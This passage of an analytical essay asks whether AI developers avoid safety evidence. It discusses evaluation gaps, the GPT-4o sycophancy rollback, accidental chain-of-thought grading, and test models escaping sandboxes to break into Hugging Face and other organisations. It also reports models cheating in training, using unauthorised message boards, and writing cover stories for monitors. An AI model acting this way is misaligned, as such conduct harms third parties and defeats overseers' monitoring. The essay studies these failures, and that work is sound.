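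Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and a filter catches 95% of those. Reviewers would have to read about 2 million of the conversations it let through to find one miss. A company could estimate the miss rate with less reading by adding known test cases to its live traffic, though the result would depend on how closely the test cases resembled real attacks.

### Training and internal deployment

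Public audits reveal least about the period before release. The agent index excludes products that companies use only internally. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after", which implies that the company does some testing, but late. The institute also credits Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its safety framework.

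Developers observe their models during training. In 2025 OpenAI published experiments in which one model read another's chain of thought during training and detected plans to cheat on coding tasks. Developers have a commercial reason to look for such cheating, since a model that learns to cheat on its tests may not learn to write working software. The missing evidence from training is therefore more likely to be private than nonexistent.

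### Models at their most capable

A capability evaluation is informative only if testers get the best performance they can from the model, because a weak effort can make a dangerous model look safe. Researchers call getting this performance elicitation, and it may involve giving the model tools, more time or several attempts.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses a published reporting standard to assess how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described chemical and biological tests in their spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or a concrete description of what result would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available.

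The format of a test can hide a model's improvement, as it did for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI gave o3 and an older model, o1, a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, with one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so an immature method is a likelier explanation for OpenAI's use of the easier format than strategic ignorance.

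The Gemini report's omission of human expert scores is harder to excuse, because including them required no new experiment. Google DeepMind compared the model only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the human scores for one test came from a harder version than the model's. Without this comparison, readers couldn't tell that the model was performing at an expert's level.

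Reporting on this point may have improved since then. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and misaligned behaviour for their "strong elicitation". It also noted that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' propensity to misbehave. Another weakness of propensity tests is that a model may detect signs of a test and behave differently than it would with a real user.

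### Evidence on model welfare

Model welfare concerns whether an AI system has experiences or interests that matter morally. The possibility is controversial, but *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) cites a survey in which only 3% of consciousness scientists answered "no" when asked whether machines could be conscious now or in the future.

Asking a chatbot whether it is in pain reveals little, because it learned to write from text by people who feel pain. Perez and Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as how likely they are to get a problem right. If that ability carried over to unfamiliar questions, a model's answers about pain or desire might count as evidence. Researchers could then check whether similar models gave consistent answers, and whether the answers matched anything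 measurable inside the model. Perez and Long were not confident that the method would work.

They also recognised that developers have incentives to bias models' answers about having feelings. During training, raters may reward or penalise claims to have feelings, and the model learns to give the answers they prefer. A company that sells a virtual companion may profit from a chatbot that professes love, while one that sells office software may prefer a chatbot that denies having feelings. Such denials also spare the company questions about how it treats its models.

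A developer can have a good reason to train a model to deny having feelings, since claiming to have them might mislead users. Whatever the reason, the training makes the model's answers about whether it has feelings useless as evidence, so knowledge can be lost even when no one refuses to run a test.

Developers have published some evidence since 2023. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included a welfare assessment that examined which tasks the model tended to choose or avoid. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that Long leads, also interviewed the model for the card and warned that its answers about itself were highly suggestible. The assessment therefore could not establish whether the model had experiences, and Anthropic published it before anyone had a reliable way to do so.

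### Seven candidate gaps

The table lists seven measurements that would help people judge the safety or treatment of AI systems. Developers release new system cards every few weeks, so some of these gaps may have narrowed since the latest audits.

| Measurement | Status | Latest evidence | Who would lose by a bad answer | Best innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in real use | Published for a few harms; otherwise not known to be measured | Partnership on AI found in 2026 that the prevalence of most harms was unknown | Companies with popular products | Failures are hard to recognise in a conversation |
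| Behaviour during training and internal deployment | Measured but mostly private | The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI in 2026 to test before broad internal use | Developers that would have to delay a model or restrict its use by staff | Detailed records would reveal trade secrets |
| Long-term effects on users | Published for periods of weeks; not known to be measured over years | OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week trial | Companies that depend on heavy users | Long studies are slow, and models change while they run |
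| How often safeguards and monitors miss failures | Published for some simulated attacks; not known to be measured in real use | Anthropic published a miss rate for its classifiers | Developers that advertise their safeguards | Misses are rare and hard to find, and details could help attackers |
| Propensity under realistic conditions | Published for some models | The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Alibaba in 2026 | Developers whose models misbehave | A model may behave differently in a test |
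| Tests of a model at its most capable | Published, but often without enough detail to check | Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in three reports from 2025 | Developers that would have to add costly safeguards | Time before release is short, and better methods may appear later |
| Evidence on model welfare | Published by Anthropic; not known to be measured by most others | Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | Developers that would have to change how they train or use models | No one has a reliable method |

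### How well the economic prediction fits

Companies report on capability and safety differently, which broadly fits the prediction that they favour tests that can win customers over tests that can create duties. Reuel and colleagues also found that, of their seven subjects, developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, which fits the same prediction. Their interviewees explained that offensive output damages a company's reputation, so a good result has commercial value.

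Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure ability. This gap is less familiar but fits the pattern of strategic ignorance even better. A model that has seen the questions can score well from memory. The developer has both the training data and the test, so it can compare them more easily than anyone else, but a large overlap would undermine the scores it advertises. A simple comparison can miss rewritten questions, and details of the training data might help people suing over copyright, but a developer could still report an approximate percentage.

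The prediction fails for biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tested their models for biological weapons risks and published results, even though few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of virology and a high score can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards. All three had publicly promised to run these tests, and breaking a public promise also has consequences. Some of their employees may simply have wanted to know the answer. The prediction is more accurate about the details of the reports, which were least complete on points that would let outsiders challenge the conclusions.

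Strategic ignorance also fails to explain what Anthropic did on model welfare. The company published an assessment that few customers had asked for and could have led to new obligations. But the result was too uncertain to require any particular change, so publishing it was less risky than publishing a firm finding of harm would have been.

Companies have neglected long-term effects on users, which fits the prediction but isn't a strong test of it, because universities have neglected the subject too and a study that lasts years is expensive for anyone. Failure rates in real use are a better test for companies that host their own chatbots. Those companies already have the conversations and have measured a few harms in them, so they could use similar methods to measure other harms at modest cost.

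## Incidents that exposed missing or unread evidence

Public audits can't show whether a company skipped a test or kept the result private, but after a public failure, companies sometimes explain what happened. For four cases from 2025 and 2026, there are unusually detailed accounts of which measurement tool was missing or unused and what it took to find the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

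OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually does more of whatever scores well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

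Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, personality and safety. It had no test that tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Because people often enjoy flattery, OpenAI could not tell from this trial whether the new version was more helpful or just more flattering.

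OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy, but it did have a warning. Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the update's good test results and chose to release it.

User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring of early use revealed the problem within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

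OpenAI's account does not include the cost of the missing test, but the cost was probably small. Anthropic's sycophancy test dated from 2022, and OpenAI was already researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to that process and block releases over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to publish the known limitations of each update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one that followed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* was harsher, contrasting the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

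OpenAI said that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so heavily for personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus. That explains why the test had a low priority, but not why it didn't exist, since OpenAI had chosen to study ChatGPT's emotional effects in 2024. In their accounts, neither OpenAI nor its critics give evidence that anyone avoided the test for fear of the result. A team that wanted people to like its product, and measured whether they did, could have made the same mistake without fearing the result.

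### Training that graded the chain of thought

In the second case, developers accidentally put one of their own sources of evidence at risk, the model's chain of thought. It is useful evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to keep things out of it. In reinforcement learning, a second model called a grader often scores each attempt. If the chain of thought contains a plan to cheat and the grader lowers the score for it, the model will write fewer such plans. The model may have stopped planning to cheat or only stopped writing the plans down.

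OpenAI's policy was to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. In 2026, the company discovered that it had broken this policy while training several models it had already released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI had built a system to detect the mistake automatically and used it to scan past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

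Outsiders had no way to notice the error. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had earlier praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it. The praise appeared in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which criticised Anthropic for the same error. Graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research noted in Anthropic's favour that the company did not rely much on the chain of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so protecting it had not been a top priority.

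OpenAI investigated whether the error had done damage and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how much monitors can learn from the chain of thought also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference on this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

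Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare statements. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, this would involve about 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's measurements could easily miss such a small effect, but its training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop making such statements. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

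If it did, the loss would be hard to detect later, because a model that has learned not to mention a bad goal looks much like one without the goal.

Finding the error required a detector and records of past training, which OpenAI already had. Working out the consequences was harder, since the most direct method is to train the model again. The detector should also catch future errors of this kind. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. It withheld the scale of the training because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

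### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, also took part.

OpenAI already had monitors that search a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on most of its staff's work with coding agents and on many training runs, but not on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate what OpenAI could have done in July, because the company has since improved its monitoring with hindsight from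 the investigation.

OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards for the evaluations, because evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks the model's actions, but a poor reason to go without a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and doesn't change its score. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gives another explanation, that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployment and the training of its most advanced models.

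Other instruments had also produced warnings. The table draws on OpenAI's timeline, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the incident in July did not know how significant this was |
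| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| July 4 | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal software service | The security team investigated, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
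| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and linked its models to Hugging Face the next day |

Evidence was therefore lost in both collection and review. The most useful monitors were not run. Staff looked at each warning from the other tools, but nobody with the authority to stop the evaluations put the warnings together. By the time OpenAI learned about the breach, roughly a week after it happened, Hugging Face had detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

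The public learned about the warnings gradually. In the first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it. OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference on August 5, and the June 27 alert appeared in the technical report of August 26. A separate investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered only the events of July 7 to 13.

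OpenAI estimates that the computing power needed for monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, delayed the release of its next model, Astra, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

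OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The June 27 evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require somebody to justify continuing. Laboratory experiments on willful ignorance found that changing the default can have a large effect on individuals, but the rule covers only alerts that OpenAI classifies as that serious.

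### Anthropic's search of its past runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest happened in April.

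Anthropic had told Claude that the tests had no internet connection, but some of them did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments. Claude initially mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, and neither company realised what was happening.

This is the clearest of the four cases of unread evidence, because the transcripts had been in Anthropic's records for up to about three months. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real, and this did not make it stop. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three attacked organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

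Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the problem. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic needed to search all the runs, which it could hardly have done in two days without software. It could also have taken the simpler precaution of checking before the tests whether the supposedly offline computers could reach the internet. Anthropic now lists this check among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

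The search took two days, but its results disrupted Anthropic's work far more than the search did. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. At the start of September, part of that training was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools. In the economic models of third-party harm, the cost of a test is likewise a small part of what a developer expects to lose by running it. Anthropic searched the transcripts, which a developer that cared only about those losses would not have done.

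Anthropic says it will monitor more of its evaluation transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also encouraged other developers to search their own records.

Meta soon reported a similar incident. Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner. That partner was also Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta may therefore have had a common cause, and the two companies may not have discovered them independently. Anthropic had told Irregular about its findings on July 27, ten days before Moon's article, and Irregular had begun its own investigation.

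The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that British government researchers also disclosed that models had gone outside their test environments. Within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, three other organisations had described comparable behaviour. Anthropic, at least, already had records of its incidents when OpenAI made its announcement.

### Monitoring of OpenAI's training runs

In 2026, outside testers found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testers began their work. OpenAI says it monitored many of the runs for its most advanced models before the Hugging Face incident, but it acknowledged in its August announcement that it did not cover every run in which models used tools. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs, dates or kinds of monitoring.

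After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found a problem that any existing monitoring had failed to prevent. As training progressed, the model had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of its tools. Unauthorised communication between agents had also become more common. Training had rewarded some of this cheating and so may have taught the model habits that reappeared in the evaluations. Someone watching a monitor could have noticed the trend weeks earlier.

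OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, it determined that Astra might have hacking abilities at the level it calls critical, and it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. *How we measure alignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in December, lists monitoring during training as one of the company's standard methods.

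Cost is a more serious explanation here than in the other cases. Over a year, a 20% overhead equals about ten weeks of the computing that OpenAI monitors. If an accident led only to a two-week pause in training, a company might reasonably decide that monitoring wasn't worth it. But this incident also led OpenAI to put a training run on hold and move staff to other work, and it brought legal investigations. It also harmed Hugging Face, and a company considering only its own losses would ignore that harm.

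OpenAI could also have searched stored records from a sample of its training runs every week or so, which would have cost less than live monitoring. These searches would not have stopped an intrusion in progress, but they might have revealed the growing habit of cheating before the July evaluations. The cost of live monitoring can explain why OpenAI didn't watch everything as it happened, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI didn't check the records later.

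### Whether the companies were avoiding the evidence

Someone who suspects strategic ignorance can point to how quickly the companies found the evidence once they looked. Anthropic took two days to find intrusions it had overlooked since April. OpenAI found its grading errors by running new software over old records, and recognised its sycophancy problem over a weekend. The companies had the data and most of the methods. OpenAI also made comparable measurements elsewhere, such as monitoring its coding agents and testing whether users liked GPT-4o.

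But hindsight makes these searches look easier than they were. By July 23, Anthropic knew what kind of failure to look for and that a competitor's models had already produced it. In June, the same transcripts could have contained many other problems, and searching for all of them would have taken much longer than two days. This excuse applies better to the trend in OpenAI's training runs than to Anthropic's test environments, because a company can check that a computer meant to be offline is actually offline without knowing about any earlier failure.

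However, all the companies published what they found, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of concealment. This is weaker evidence if they could not have kept quiet. Millions of people had used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI had to say something. Hugging Face had already announced the July breach and was investigating it, so OpenAI might have been identified anyway. Even so, OpenAI published its technical report in the same week that the Alabama subpoena arrived, and included warnings that its staff had failed to act on.

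Anthropic had more of a choice about going public, because the organisations it contacted had not noticed the intrusions and it could have informed them privately. OpenAI's disclosure about graders is stronger evidence still, since there were no victims to notify and outsiders could not have discovered the error. OpenAI also built the detector that found the error, which a company trying to stay ignorant would not have done.

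But a company can be honest about what it finds and still avoid looking. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must publish its results has less to gain from a test, so a developer that feels bound to publish bad news might put off a search that could produce some. Once a competitor has admitted a problem, the developer has more reason to look. A second admission attracts less attention than the first, and the developer would look worse if someone later found that it had never checked. Anthropic's timing is consistent with this account, and equally consistent with a safety team that read the news on July 21 and wondered whether the same thing had happened to them.

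Neglect is the simpler explanation for most of what happened. OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, and Anthropic trusted a supplier. No document or witness has shown that a manager in any of the four cases refused to look for evidence for fear of what might be found, whereas several witnesses allege this about Meta's surveys. Incentives may still have influenced which risks got attention. OpenAI's release process for GPT-4o included several ways to check whether users were happy but no formal way to check whether the model was pleasing them too much.

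### Failures that nobody found

Both readings rely on these cases, which can't show how often AI developers miss or hide failures because they include only failures that were found and made public.

Suppose developers have had 100 serious failures. A two-day search would expose 50 of them, while the other 50 would take a year of work to find. The developers search for two days in every case, then publish 25 of the failures they find and hide the other 25. The public hears only about failures that were quick to find and that the company disclosed, so an observer might wrongly conclude that evidence of failure is usually quick to find and that developers usually publish it.

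Incident reports over-represent companies that investigate themselves and publish the results. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would not appear at all. Three of the four cases here mainly concern OpenAI, which may reflect how much it has published more than how often it fails. Court archives have nearly the opposite bias, because lawsuits tend to open the files of companies that had something to hide.

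Anthropic's report is unusual because it gives the number of runs searched as well as the number of incidents found. Readers can therefore calculate how rare the detected intrusions were among those runs, but not how many the search missed. If developers ran such searches on a fixed schedule and published both numbers each time, even when they found nothing, the record would no longer depend on a scandal at another company prompting a search.

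## What insiders report and how AI companies explain the gaps

When companies describe an incident, they rarely explain why nobody looked for the problem sooner. Employees may know, because some heard what managers said when someone proposed a test. Their testimony is the most direct evidence of motive, but it is easily biased. A researcher who resigned in protest has a reason to describe the company harshly, while one who stays has a salary and shares to protect. Until 2024, OpenAI also had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, a practice that became public after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

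Insiders complain that companies overrule their advice, keep findings private or leave research undone. Only leaving research undone can be strategic ignorance in the strict sense, and only if the company wanted to avoid the answer. Most public testimony about AI developers is about overruled advice and private findings.

### Advice that companies overruled

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, so he helped produce much of what outsiders know about its models. He quit after three and a half years and explained why in an October 3, 2026 essay in The Atlantic. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch and leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

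Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company that works this way learns about failures only after they happen. Unnamed sources had earlier told Fortune (2024) that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. Robinson's published complaints are about hurry, which can leave the same gaps in testing as deliberate avoidance.

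Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He was accusing the companies of knowingly accepting a danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more outside observers and for companies and countries to cooperate on pacing AI development.

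*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitors. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

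OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

If the sources are right, the companies ran the tests and got bad results, so they weren't avoiding the evidence. But some staff want to keep the most capable models inside the companies, where customers and journalists couldn't test them. Cover stories in a model's chain of thought are a separate problem, because a developer could read every chain of thought and still miss the failure.

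### Findings that stayed inside

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relays reporting by Wired. He had grown frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. Sources said at least one other team member had also left. OpenAI was accused of censoring its economists to play down the harm AI might do.

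OpenAI's economists describe their work differently in *The “How” and “Why”*, where they list layoffs among the subjects they measure and say they want to show where AI may cause disruption. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against overstating immediate disruption or understating the long-run impact. Morningstar reports that the study puts 18% of US jobs at relatively high risk in the near term, but expects reorganisation or growth in those jobs more often than losses.

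About 160 million people work in the United States, so 18% is nearly 29 million jobs. OpenAI is evidently willing to publish on the subject. However, Morningstar describes the study as countering gloomier forecasts, and an advocacy arm would also want to counter them. To judge the accusation, outsiders would need to see what the team proposed or finished but didn't publish.

Cunningham's message deserves some weight because he wrote it for colleagues who could have contradicted him. His new employer, METR, evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, so he now has a professional interest in independent research. Others had complained of similar limits earlier. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish.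 OpenAI did not respond to that article. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on OpenAI's readiness for such systems, explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he left in 2024 partly to have "more freedom to publish". He also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work, so he was not writing as an embittered critic.

Limits on publication can also prevent research from starting. An economist who expects managers to block a paper on job losses may study something else, and the company then stays ignorant even though no one rejected a proposal.

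### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

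The researchers dispute this. Korbak was a point of contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was negotiating a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

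In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article in Fortune, Koch and two co-writers (2026) treat the firings as proof that AI companies can't regulate themselves. All three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. They point out that OpenAI's president had just signed an accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside evaluator. They say OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an incident involving a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of such delays that the company hadn't been as fast as it would have liked.

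Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, because OpenAI hasn't said what information it accuses the researchers of mishandling. METR could help by explaining what Korbak told it and whether its agreement with OpenAI covered that. Even by the researchers' account, the dispute is about who may hear a finding. But the researchers fear that the firings have discouraged open disagreement, and employees who are afraid to discuss a problem may also be slower to investigate one.

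### Research that developers left undone

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would work on controlling AI far more capable than people. The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew. That is at most a tenth of the promised amount, so the team probably had to give up experiments it wanted to run. OpenAI could use the same computers for products, which is enough to explain the shortfall without any fear of the results. Altman told the magazine that his outlook didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety work, which suggests a lack of interest.

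Tech Brew also reports that an independent investigation into the allegations behind the board's attempt to remove Altman produced no written report. Leaving findings unwritten is a way to avoid keeping knowledge, since nobody can leak or subpoena a report that doesn't exist. But this investigation concerned an executive's conduct, and no witness has publicly explained why it produced no written report.

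### Deployers that preferred not to ask about race

The clearest testimony about avoiding an answer comes from companies that use algorithms to make decisions about people. A company that screens job applicants with software needs to know each applicant's race to check directly whether the software treats Black and white applicants differently. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on such checks or on the rules around them for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020). Most were at for-profit technology companies. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had users' age and gender and often used them to look for bias. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race.

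Some of their reasons concerned privacy. European data protection law treats data about race as especially sensitive, and many companies avoided collecting it on a large scale, although few participants thought the law banned this entirely. One manager expected people who already distrusted the company with their data to be suspicious if it asked about their race.

Participants also feared that finding discrimination without a clear plan to fix it would expose the company to lawsuits. One described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results would leak or end up in litigation. Participants said it was often easier not to collect the data, unless the company was under outside pressure or wanted to be known for its fairness.

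Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) later found the same legal worry in American lending when they interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model*. One lawyer said that a firm that tests for discrimination when no law requires it may increase its own legal risk. Lenders covered by fair lending law did test, mainly because they expected government examiners to check. Another lawyer said that without the legal risk, the firm would not review its models for discrimination.

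These lenders usually estimate race from a borrower's surname and address. Because regulators accept the estimates, lenders have an incentive not to ask borrowers directly, even though self-reported answers would be more accurate. Black and colleagues suggest that the law may also discourage lenders from asking, because a lender that collects such data must test for discrimination. By not asking, a lender avoids that duty, as in the economic models where knowledge creates an obligation. One engineer said firms were "not very interested" in testing for protected characteristics other than race and sex, because regulators were satisfied with what they already did.

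The researchers in both studies interviewed volunteers they found partly through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common this behaviour is. But the participants had little to gain from admitting it, and two largely separate research teams heard similar reasoning years apart. An AI developer's lawyers could apply the same reasoning to a study of distressed chatbot users, although neither team asked about that.

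### The companies' case

AI developers can answer the charge of strategic ignorance by pointing to what they have published, such as OpenAI's study of heavy users and Anthropic's report on break-ins by its models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged in its technical paper that the model was harder to monitor. Koch and the other writers use that admission and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach against the company, but they could do so only because OpenAI had published both.

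Developers also let outside groups examine their models, as OpenAI has with METR and Anthropic has with Eleos AI Research. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would avoid people whose job is to find faults.

The interviews on race support the privacy defence more strongly than a company's own claims could. Andrus and colleagues decline to recommend simply making demographic data easier to collect, and many of the practitioners who wanted the data worried about consent and misuse. One social media team asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, and the consensus was no.

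Testing is also dangerous. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests of hacking ability, and requiring more of these tests could cause more break-ins unless the rule also required secure test environments and constant monitoring. Companies can cite this danger as a reason not to test for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave old transcripts unread.

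A reputation for safety could change both what a developer publishes and what it looks for. Suppose a search has a 30% chance of finding a fault, and the developer would lose 10 by publishing it. If the developer hides the fault, there is a 20% chance of a leak. An ordinary developer would lose 30 from a leak, so its average loss from hiding the fault is 6, and it hides it. A developer known for safety would lose 100 from a leak, because customers and staff had trusted it. Its average loss from hiding the fault would be 20, so it publishes.

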